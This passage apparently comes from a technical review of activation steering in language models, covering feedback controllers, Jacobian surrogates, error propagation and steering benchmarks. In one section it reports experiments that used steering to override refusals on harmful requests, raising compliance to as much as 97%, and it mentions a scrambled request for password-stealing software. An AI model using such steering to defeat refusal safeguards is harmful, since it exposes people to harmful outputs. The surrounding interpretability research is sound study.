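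For arbitrary prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. Even for prompts about a single concept, clouds, it was only around 0.5 in middle layers. This is well above the score of random matrices, and three other models gave similar results. But many steering methods edit the middle layers, where the strongest responses change a good deal from prompt to prompt.

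The score also doesn't depend on which inputs cause the response. Suppose one layer copies the first entry of its input to its first output, and a second layer copies the second entry of its input to its first output. They would get the maximum score of 1 because both respond in the same output direction, but editing the first entry would change only the first layer's output. A more direct test for steering would apply Jacobians from different prompts to the same steering direction v_k and compare the results.

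Skifstad and colleagues also ran the controller on mismatched prompts, for example making the model's activations follow those from a code prompt while it processed a Japanese one. Similarity was lower between different kinds of text than within one kind, but the controller still tracked its target stably. This may be partly because feedback can correct for a poor Jacobian at the next layer.

### Fewer toxic replies

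The main tests use 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the same dataset as in the PID experiments, with five runs each. For comparison, they include a PID controller that measures the same shortfall as LQR on the current prompt but uses no Jacobians. The table gives the share of toxic replies.

| Model | Unsteered | PID, fixed vectors | PID, same target as LQR | LQR | Reduction with LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
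| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 23× |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 43× |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 27× |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | – | 0.28% | 0.22% | 17× |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | – | 2.32% | 1.12% | 5× |

Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction in toxic replies as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but the factors for the four models in their main results range from 17 to 43. These factors are imprecise because so few toxic replies remain. On Llama-3-8B, the number fell from 257 in 5,000 to 6, and three more toxic replies would have lowered the factor from 43 to 29. The 70-billion-parameter model, which they tested less extensively, improved much less.

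The steering directions derived from RealToxicityPrompts also worked on a second dataset. On prompts from the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments, LQR lowered Llama-3-8B's toxicity rate from 7.18% to 0.24%.

LQR had the lowest toxicity rate on all five models in the table, but it made the text less fluent on some of them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, here Mistral 7B, and a sharp rise usually means worse writing. It rose from 8.95 to 12.26 on Gemma-2-2B and from 6.74 to 8.35 on Llama-3-8B, with smaller increases on the three larger models. On Qwen-2.5-3B it rose from 8.96 to 22.35. On Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT reached 0.50% toxicity without increasing perplexity. LQR removed about three more toxic replies per 1,000 than Mean-AcT but made the text noticeably less fluent. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within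 about a point of the original on the first four models in the table.

### How much the Jacobians add

Judging by the two PID columns, the new target and online measurement seem to have made little difference on the two smaller models but a large difference on Qwen-2.5-14B, where fixed vectors didn't work at all. Adding the Jacobians cut the rate by another factor of four to six on the first three models. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the gap between LQR and PID with the same target is too small to distinguish from chance.

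These comparisons use each method's best setting, and LQR's had slightly higher perplexity than PID's on the first three models, so part of LQR's advantage could come from steering harder. Skifstad and colleagues also varied λ for both controllers on a set of highly toxic prompts. At equal values of λ up to 1.5, PID generally gave lower toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B at λ = 1, 4.5% of replies were toxic with PID and 12.4% with LQR. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that LQR does worse at these settings because its cost function also penalizes large edits.

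The two controllers steer with different strength at the same λ, so comparing their text at similar levels of toxicity is fairer and more informative than comparing it at equal λ. The next table uses the λ that brought each method closest to 1% toxic replies. Diversity is the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, and low values indicate repetitive text.

| Model | Diversity, unsteered | PID, same target: toxicity, diversity | LQR: toxicity, diversity |
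|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 1.0%, 0.40 | 0.8%, 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.4%, 0.58 | 1.0%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.63 | 1.2%, 0.33 | 2.0%, 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.7%, 0.27 | 1.3%, 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 1.0%, 0.63 | 1.5%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.76 | 1.0%, 0.70 | 0.0%, 0.76 |

LQR preserved diversity better on the Llama and Qwen models, and PID did better on both Gemma models. The Jacobians therefore seem to help with strong steering on some models, while simple feedback is enough on others. The steps in λ were coarse, so finer tuning could narrow some of these gaps. Diversity is also an imperfect measure, since nonsense can be varied. For example, in the main tests, PID on Qwen-2.5-3B produced text with a diversity of 0.84 but a perplexity of 376.

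A more precise control experiment would keep the LQR controller but replace every Jacobian with the identity matrix. The cost function, target and feedback would stay the same, so any drop in performance would measure what the surrogate contributes.

### More truthful answers, with a loss of knowledge

Skifstad and colleagues also steered models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to answer.

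| Model | Unsteered | PID, same target | LQR | MMLU, unsteered to LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 to 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 to 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 to 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 to 75.4 |

The Jacobians improved results a lot on two of the models, moderately on the largest, and hardly at all on Llama-3-8B. But the two Qwen models lost more than seven points on MMLU, which is a poor result for a method meant to make answers more accurate. Such a loss is avoidable. ODESteer, a rival method that moves the activation in small steps along a learned gradient, raised the truthfulness score of Qwen-2.5-14B to 71.6 with a loss of less than one point on MMLU.

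The truthfulness gains may also be partly specific to the benchmark. Skifstad and colleagues took their steering directions from its multiple-choice version and tested on its open-ended version, which asks the same questions. The competing methods had the same advantage, so this affects the size of the gains more than the ranking. Two of those methods, Linear-AcT and PID with fixed vectors, can't be ranked on Llama-3-8B because their reported truthfulness scores exactly match those for Gemma-2-2B.

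Skifstad and colleagues dropped the April version's claim of state-of-the-art results from the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing, but they still describe the method as better than baseline steering methods.

### Computing and running the controller

The Jacobians and gains are computed once, offline. For Qwen-2.5-14B, computing the Jacobians with Jacobian-vector products takes about 4 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 13 for computing them directly. During generation, the controller slows this model from 31.5 to 21.5 tokens per second, which adds about 1.5 seconds per 100 tokens. Adding a fixed vector instead adds almost no time.

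Some of this overhead looks avoidable. Skifstad and colleagues keep the full gain matrices in memory, which takes about 2 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Since the control law uses only the product K_k v_k, an experimenter steering one concept could instead store that vector for each layer, which would take less than a megabyte in total.

Larger state spaces still need a smaller surrogate. Hong and colleagues use the same backward recursion for their video generator, but only in the reduced 64-dimensional space. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies LQR to models that generate a robot's actions, to make them less sensitive to irrelevant features of a scene.

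### Deriving the direction itself

LQR starts from a direction already found by contrasting prompts. The direction can also come from derivatives, as the lens vectors of the previous section do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests how well these vectors predict an edit's side effects. It added the lens vectors of 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each of 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, for at least 92% of the words, adding a word's vector made that word the most probable of 1,500 candidates.

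To first order, the effect on any other word should be proportional to the dot product of the two words' lens vectors. The measured changes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with this prediction, compared with 0.04 at most when the words were shuffled. An averaged Jacobian can therefore rank an edit's side effects fairly well, even when the edit is strong enough to change the top word. The predicted sizes of these effects are again untested.

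A steering direction can also be computed from the Jacobian J from an early layer to a later one on some prompt, without contrasting prompts or a chosen word. The direction v of length 1 that makes ‖Jv‖ largest is the first right singular vector of J, the direction to which the later layer is most sensitive. Power iteration finds it without computing J in full, by repeatedly multiplying a random starting vector by J and then by Jᵀ and scaling the result back to length 1. If J stretches one axis by 3 and another by 1, a starting vector of (1, 1) becomes proportional to (9, 1) after one round and (81, 1) after two. This method doesn't show what the direction means. It might control whether the model refuses a request, or only how it formats a list, and the experimenter has to steer with it and read the output to find out.

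### Turning fine-tuning into a vector

Fine-tuning is often a more reliable way to change behaviour than steering, so it makes sense to ask which activation edit would imitate it. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from LoRA adapters, compact weight changes learned by fine-tuning. They multiply each adapter k by a strength s_k, where 0 gives the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one, and linearize the activation h in these strengths:

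h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + Σ_k s_k ∂h/∂s_k

The derivative is the steering vector for behaviour k. It differs between prompts, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many of them. They also derive a bound on the linearization error that grows with the curvature of h and the square of the strengths. For example, if two successive layers each multiply their input by 1 and fine-tuning raises both factors to 1.5, the true output at full strength is 2.25 times the input, while the first-order estimate is 2 times the input. To reduce such errors, Kunda and colleagues add trained correction terms, chosen partly to lower the curvature, to the combined adapters.

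They tested three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) alone and in combination on three models, steering at one layer. With first-order steering, the requested style appeared 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for Linear-AcT, the best existing steering method. Removing the correction terms lowered the average to 42.6%. Most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where first-order steering scored 64.7% and the best competitor 25.4%. Its lead was only 3.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B. The combined adapters scored 79.9%, but they changed the weights at every layer, so the shortfall in steering reflects the restriction to one layer as well as the linear approximation.

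Where an edit is made also limits how well it can imitate fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its input in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. The two have similar first-order effects, except that an input edit can't reproduce a change to the MLP's last weight matrix. Editing the MLP's output solves this but misses changes in attention and in the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. In a Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the output of the whole layer. They therefore edit after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. Edits trained there came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. These edits are learned functions of the activation, so a fixed steering vector might not do as well.

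Even an edit at that point can't reproduce every weight change, because it acts on the sum of the residual stream x and the MLP's output F(x). Suppose F is a ReLU, so that inputs of 2 and −2 give sums of 4 and −2. Fine-tuning that doubles F changes these sums to 6 and −2. An edit that multiplies the sum by 1.5 also turns 4 into 6, but it turns −2 into −3. Adila and colleagues found that training weights and activation edits together improved on either method alone by up to 3.8%, provided they kept the two from learning the same change.

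## How surrogate error grows into steering error

When an experimenter computes an edit from a surrogate, the surrogate's errors become errors in the edit. How far the result is from the target depends on the size of the surrogate's error at each layer and on how later layers change that error.

### Errors of size, direction and sign

Suppose a surrogate gives three layers gains of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the planner wants to raise a concept score by 0.2. Nettasinghe and Joseph's minimum-energy schedule multiplies each gain by 0.2/0.21, so the inputs are 0.381, 0.190 and 0.095. With h for the surrogate's gains and g for the true ones, the score actually moves by

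shift = 0.2 × (h · g)/‖h‖² = 0.2 × (‖g‖/‖h‖) × cos(h, g)

The ratio of lengths measures errors of size, and the cosine measures errors of direction, which here mean that the surrogate incorrectly predicts which layers matter. The same formula holds within a single layer if h is the predicted gradient of the score with respect to the activation and g is the true gradient.

| Error in the surrogate | True gains | Shift in the score |
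|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.200 |
| Wrong size | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Wrong direction | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.114 |
| Wrong sign at the first layer | −0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.105 |
| Missing component that adds −0.3 at the first layer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.086 |

An error in size is the easiest to fix, because doubling the edit restores the full shift of 0.2. When the direction is wrong, multiplying the edit by 1.75 also reaches 0.2, but it takes three times the energy of a schedule based on the true gains. The extra energy goes into layers that barely affect the score and may affect other things. A wrong sign is worse, because a stronger edit moves the score further the wrong way.

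A missing component can produce any of these errors, depending on what it does. It can also leave the score as planned but change something the surrogate doesn't track, such as the fluency of the text. A planner who measures only the final score can't distinguish a shift of 0.100 caused by wrong sizes from a shift of 0.114 caused by wrong directions. Measuring the gain at each layer would distinguish them.

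For ordinary steering vectors, errors in direction seem to matter more than errors in strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why difference-in-means vectors work for some behaviours and not for others. In every dataset, the lengths of the individual activation differences clustered around one value, so the required strength was predictable. Their directions agreed much more closely in some datasets than in others, and steering worked better where they agreed. These errors come from the contrast between prompts rather than from a model of later layers, but in both cases changing the strength can't fix the direction.

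A surrogate can also predict the right sign for a small edit and the wrong sign for a large one. Suppose we want to lower a loss, and an edit of size s changes it by −0.1s + 0.5s². A linear surrogate keeps only the first term, so it predicts that any positive s lowers the loss. At s = 0.1 the loss does fall, by 0.005, but at s = 0.5 it rises by 0.075. Reversing the edit doesn't help, because at s = −0.5 the loss rises by 0.175.

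Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of curvature in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They computed the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector to find sharp directions, along which the loss curves most. Steering along these directions moved behaviour the wrong way in between 53% (close to chance) and 100% of cases, depending on the condition. In a jailbreaking test, they disrupted control whether the edit was positive or negative, as in the example above.

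Removing the sharp part of a steering vector cut its curvature by a median factor of four across 36 conditions. In typical settings, the vector lost less than 3% of its length and kept a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original. Two vectors with nearly the same length and direction can therefore differ considerably in how far a linear surrogate can be trusted.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

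Let δ_k be the real change in the activation at layer k, and p_k the change that the surrogate predicts. The real layer turns δ_k into A_k δ_k + r_k(δ_k), where A_k is its true Jacobian and r_k is the remainder that linearization leaves out. The surrogate uses some other matrix, M_k. Both then add the same edit u_k:

δ_{k+1} = A_k δ_k + r_k(δ_k) + u_k

p_{k+1} = M_k p_k + u_k

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a recursion for the error e_k = δ_k − p_k:

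e_{k+1} = A_k e_k + (A_k − M_k) p_k + r_k(δ_k)

The first term is the old error after the real layer has acted on it. The second comes from wrong slopes in the surrogate, and the third from curvature in the network. If we call the sum of the second and third terms d_k, the new error at layer k, and apply the formula repeatedly, we get

e_{k+1} = d_k + A_k d_{k−1} + A_k A_{k−1} d_{k−2} + …

An early error passes through more layers than a late one, so its final size depends on whether those layers amplify or shrink it. Suppose each of 20 layers adds a new error of size d and multiplies the old error by a. If all the errors point the same way, the total is

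d (1 + a + a² + … + a¹⁹)

If the errors are all perpendicular to one another, the size of the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than the sum of their sizes.

| Factor per layer, a | Total if errors align | Total if errors are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.9 d | 1.7 d |
| 1.0 | 20 d | 4.5 d |
| 1.1 | 57.3 d | 14.5 d |

The natural starting assumption for a transformer is that each layer multiplies an earlier error by a factor of 1, because the residual stream carries the error forward unchanged unless attention or an MLP responds to it. With a factor of 1.1, the first layer's error ends up six times as large as the last layer's, so accuracy matters most in the early layers. With a factor of 0.8, only 1.4% of the first layer's error remains at the end.

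Errors in slope can also compound, because each layer's error is proportional to the change it receives. If every real layer amplifies a change by 5% more than the surrogate predicts, the real change is 2.65 times the prediction after 20 layers. This ratio has no upper limit, whereas a cosine can never fall below −1.

*DifFRACT* points out that a small error in each block of an image generator can compound over its layers and its four denoising steps. Errors in a language model can similarly compound from token to token.

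### The tracking-error theorem

Skifstad and colleagues use a similar recursion to bound the error of a feedback controller. They take the average activations of the wanted examples, z̄_1, z̄_2 and so on, as a reference path and ask how far a steered activation can stray from it. The averages don't form an exact run of the network, since a layer's output for an average input usually differs from its average output. They call the resulting mismatch ε_k. If δz_k is the deviation from the path and the controller applies the edit −K_k δz_k, then

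δz_{k+1} = (A_k − K_k) δz_k + r_k(δz_k) − ε_k

The theorem assumes that each layer is smooth and that its remainder grows no faster than the square of the deviation:

‖r_k(δz)‖ ≤ ½ L_k ‖δz‖²

The constant L_k limits the layer's curvature. Doubling the deviation can therefore quadruple the remainder. Applying the recursion from the first layer and taking lengths gives the bound:

‖δz_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖ ‖δz_1‖ + Σ_{i<k} ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½ L_i ‖δz_i‖²)

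Φ_{k,i} is the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1, so it describes how a deviation at layer i propagates to layer k in the controlled network. The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. The sum collects the mismatch and curvature errors from each layer, after later layers have amplified or shrunk them.

In one dimension, let A − K be 0.8, L be 0.2 and the mismatch be zero. A deviation of 1 becomes at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 after one layer and 0.80 after two. For a deviation of 3, the bound grows to 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3 after one layer and 3.7 after two. The bound shrinks only for deviations below 2, so the same controller can have a useful guarantee for mild steering but not for strong steering.

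A corollary gives a similar bound for feature strength, counting only the errors that later layers carry into the steering direction v_k. Its proof assumes that the reference path already has the target strength at every layer. This can't be true for every controller setting, because the user's strength parameter λ changes the targets but not the average activations.

The theorem's controller also differs from the one Skifstad and colleagues use for steering. In the proof, the edit can respond to the whole deviation, but the steering controller responds only to the shortfall along v_k. It doesn't correct drift in other directions until some layer turns that drift into a shortfall.

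A third weakness is that the true curvature constants are unknown. Skifstad and colleagues estimated them by tracking reference paths from sampled prompts, measuring the remainder at each layer, and taking the largest value of 2‖r‖/‖δz‖². The maximum over a sample can be lower than the maximum over all prompts, so the guarantee holds only if the sample included the worst curvature or something close to it. Skifstad and colleagues mention statistical methods that would give a safer overestimate.

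On Gemma-2-2B, the bound held at every layer in ten test runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence for a worst-case claim. If 5% of prompts violated the bound, ten random runs would still show no violations 60% of the time. With jailbreak prompts, and in the mismatched test with Japanese and code prompts, the linearization errors grew and the bound became looser, but tracking stayed stable. Feedback can therefore work well even where the theorem guarantees little.

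### How fast a replacement model drifts

Ameisen and colleagues directly measured how transcoder errors grow with depth. They applied the same perturbations to their 18-layer model and to its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes from the unedited activations at every later layer. Some perturbations pushed along a feature's encoder vector, some pushed along a random direction, and some changed a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last kind closest to what happens on ordinary text.

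One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted change is s times as long as the real one, the cosine is c, and we divide the squared error by the squared length of the real change, then

normalized error = 1 + s² − 2sc

With c = 0.8 and equal lengths, this gives 0.4, so the two measurements are consistent. The best rescaling, s = 0.8, would lower the error only to 0.36, so nearly all of the error at this depth is in direction. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the replacement model is still useful one layer later.

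Predictions get worse at later layers in both direction and size. Direction worsens gradually and by a similar amount for all dictionary sizes, with slight signs that larger dictionaries do worse. Errors in size can become catastrophic, and larger dictionaries do clearly worse. For example, if the cosine has fallen to 0.5 and the prediction is three times too long, the normalized error is 1 + 9 − 3 = 7. The planner would do much better to assume that the edit had no effect.

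Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in magnitude. When an edit increases the norm of the residual stream, the local replacement model's prediction is too large, and each later layer can add to the excess. An excess of 20% per layer would compound to a factor of 6.2 after ten layers.

This doesn't explain why larger dictionaries do worse. They may do worse because a perturbation has more inactive features to switch on, as this version of the local replacement model lets new features activate. The result also fits Lindsey, Chen and colleagues' preliminary finding that transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match the MLPs' Jacobians less well as the transcoders grew.

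Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) may benefit from shorter paths because errors have fewer steps in which to compound. Squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, so for this comparison they scaled each perturbation to change the next layer by a fixed proportion.

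The many successful interventions on the same kind of graph are compatible with these results because they were an easier test. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse, because they usually edited whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They conclude that the local replacement model predicts reasonably well a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream. A planner can use the replacement model to choose a feature and forecast its nearby effects, but should measure the effect on the final output in the real network.

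### What reconstruction error contains

The error terms of a local replacement model make its unedited output exact, which makes it easy to treat them as harmless corrections. But they are specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. To see what goes wrong after an edit, write the error of a single transcoder as ε(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x). An edit δ to the input changes the MLP's real output by

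[TC(x + δ) − TC(x)] + [ε(x + δ) − ε(x)]

The local replacement model includes the first bracket and sets the second to zero. The error may be large at x + δ even if it is small at x, especially if the edit produces an activation unlike those in the transcoder's training data.

The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seems to contain structure that later layers could use, rather than just random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits this error into a nonlinear part and a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation, each about half of the total. The predictable part may consist largely of features that the SAE hasn't learned, while the nonlinear part may contain more of the error that the SAE itself introduces. Tests on artificial data only partly support this interpretation. The method worked better on data built from SAE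 vectors than on sums of random vectors, where the results didn't follow the expected straight line even without added noise.

SAE errors can also carry information about a particular sentence. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the model had to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing only the SAE errors with those from the singular version, "The girl that the assistants hate", made the singular verb more likely. Editing the features for grammatical number without changing the errors would therefore leave some of the old information in place.

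The size of a surrogate's reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a cruder substitute that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and passes the result through a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output much better, but the cruder substitute gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's. They found the same pattern in other models. Adding more trained terms to the cruder substitute improved its reconstruction but did not bring the probabilities any closer.

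Part of the pruned neurons' advantage may come from training, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map to match both the MLP's output and the model's probabilities. But even without a learned correction, pruned neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did across the late layers of Gemma 3 4B. A worse reconstruction can do less harm because, in the recursion, later Jacobians multiply each new error d before it reaches the output. A small error in a direction to which later layers are sensitive may therefore change the answer, even when a large error in another direction has no effect.

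*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested what happens to a surrogate when the network changes. It used MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts in a network's weights, to alter a single fact, and analysed the altered network with the original network's CLT. On prompts about the altered fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about related but unaltered facts, neither score changed much. Training the CLT further on general text didn't restore the replacement score.

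This result comes from changing weights rather than steering, but it is still a useful warning. The surrogate failed only on the prompts the intervention was meant to affect, and the error nodes compensated for the missing mechanism. Someone who tested the surrogate on general text, or measured only completeness, could easily have missed the failure.

The scrambled request for password-stealing software is an extreme case, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the surrogate predicts that editing those words cannot affect Haiku's refusal through these nodes. The true effect is unknown, but a planner reading the graph would take it to be zero.

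### Limits on how far the output can move

Even without a good forecast of what an edit will do, an experimenter can try to limit how much it changes the output. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive such a limit for steering that shortens a model's written reasoning. They add γv to an activation, where v has length 1, and split the resulting change in the logits into a linear part and a remainder:

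change in logits = γWv + r(γ),  ‖r(γ)‖ ≤ ½ L γ²

W is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, and L limits how fast that Jacobian changes along v. They measure the change in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It is never more than a quarter of the squared change in the logits. With a = ‖Wv‖, this gives

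KL ≤ ¼ (aγ + ½Lγ²)² = ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

For a chosen limit on the divergence, one can solve this for the largest safe strength. With a = 2, L = 100 and the limit of 0.001 that Azizi and colleagues use, the linear term alone gives a strength of 0.032, and including the curvature lowers this to 0.021. They instead solve a cubic approximation and multiply the answer by a safety factor, which gives a more conservative value of 0.016.

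The inequality is guaranteed only if a and L are correct for the given activation, and Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 calibration activations. For a they take the median, so about half of activations will respond more strongly than the formula assumes. If the true a is twice the estimate, the leading term is four times as large. For L they take the 95th percentile, which leaves out the most sharply curved cases. The tracking-error theorem's guarantee is also conditional because its constants are estimated from samples.

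The limit also applies to each token separately, and small divergences add up over a long text. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one unsteered 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 3,984 tokens per answer. At a divergence of 0.001 per token, the total for an answer of that length could reach about 4. A typical answer from the unsteered model would then be roughly 55 times less probable under steering. The true total could be higher, because earlier edited tokens also affect later ones through attention, and the one-token bound leaves this out.

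In practice, the method gave a sensible strength, close to the point where accuracy began to fall for the same model and problems. The average answer shrank from 3,984 tokens to 1,543 with accuracy almost unchanged. But a limit on divergence restricts wanted and unwanted changes equally. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* warns that too weak an edit fails to change behaviour, and a strict limit can make an edit that weak. The limit also can't correct a wrong sign, although it keeps the resulting damage small.

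### What feedback can correct

Feedback can stop errors from accumulating, even though it doesn't make the surrogate more accurate. If a real layer multiplies a deviation by 1.1 and the controller removes 0.3 times the deviation, the net factor is 0.8. Over 20 layers, this reduces the accumulated error in the earlier example from 57 times a single error to about 5 times. Keeping deviations small also limits the remainder, which grows with their square. Feedback therefore works well for errors in magnitude and steady disturbances, as long as they appear in the measurement while there are layers left to edit.

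Feedback increases the steering error when the surrogate gets the sign of an edit's effect wrong. Suppose the shortfall is 4 and the controller applies an edit at each of five layers, meant to correct half of the measured shortfall. If the edits work as expected, 0.125 remains. If each edit has the opposite effect on the next measurement, the shortfall grows by half at every layer and reaches about 30. A fixed edit with the wrong sign would also do harm, but it wouldn't get stronger as the shortfall grew.

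A controller also corrects only what it measures. Skifstad and colleagues used theirs to override refusals on 104 harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B Instruct, it cut the refusal rate from 100% to zero, but the model complied with only 14% of the requests. It neither refused the rest nor did what they asked. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that the last token's activation represents compliance and the absence of refusal as related but separate things.

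Applying the same feedback at every token raised compliance to 77% on Gemma and from 69–86% to 91–97% on four other models. Much of the missing effect evidently depended on tokens that the last-token controller did not modify, and greater accuracy at the last token would not have revealed this.

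## Failures and harm in steered models

Most steering methods take a vector from contrasting prompts or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and add it without using a surrogate to forecast how later layers will respond. Surrogate error can't cause these methods to fail, although a good forecast might have prevented the failure. If a planner did use a surrogate, attributing a failure to surrogate error requires measuring, for the same edit, both the gap between the forecast and the real activations and the damage to the text. Even with a perfect surrogate, an edit can cause harm if the planner's objective leaves out whatever the edit damages.

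### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts taken from automatic labels for SAE features. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

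They also measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
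| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, especially on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 against 0.63 for the best steering vector. The table also shows that detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering performance. A linear probe detects concepts almost as well as the best method, but steering along its direction hardly works. Choosing SAE features by detection raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered their steering score. A direction can track a concept accurately on unedited text even if later layers don't use it to produce that concept.

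Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains its steering vector while applying it to the real network. Training measures how probable the desired replies become and adjusts the vector by backpropagation, so it accounts for later layers without a surrogate. The vector is also trained to detect the concept. The supervised steering vector is trained through the network too but ranked last, so training this way isn't enough for success. Wu and colleagues didn't scale that vector to length 1 as they did the others, which may have made its strength harder to set.

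Stronger steering lowered the instruction-following rating for every method. The concept rating mostly kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so an overly strong edit there lowered both ratings. None of these vectors came from a surrogate of later layers, so surrogate error cannot have caused the damage.

### Features that respond to a concept without producing it

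SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because of how people choose features. People usually look at the texts that activate a feature, which shows what it responds to. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which make the model write about something. In Gemma 2, it found input features mostly in the first half of the network and output features mostly in the last third.

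One example is a feature in layer 8 active on the word "primary". Weak and moderate edits didn't steer the text towards it, and a strong one made the model write "school" over and over, as though it were continuing from "primary". A "hair" feature in layer 22 worked better. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and only a stronger edit made it repeat "hair".

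To find output features, Arad and colleagues first apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder vector, which gives the 20 words the feature should promote. They then strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look up the highest-ranked of those words in the model's output. The output score is

S = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the word's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the word's probability. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The test takes one run of the network per feature. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, they got the following scores.

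| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, in Arad and colleagues' test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, for comparison | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' result. Within their own test, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so the rest of the gain must come from other differences between the two set-ups. Each concept belongs to one SAE feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test. The LoRA scores cover all 500 concepts, including those the filter would have removed.

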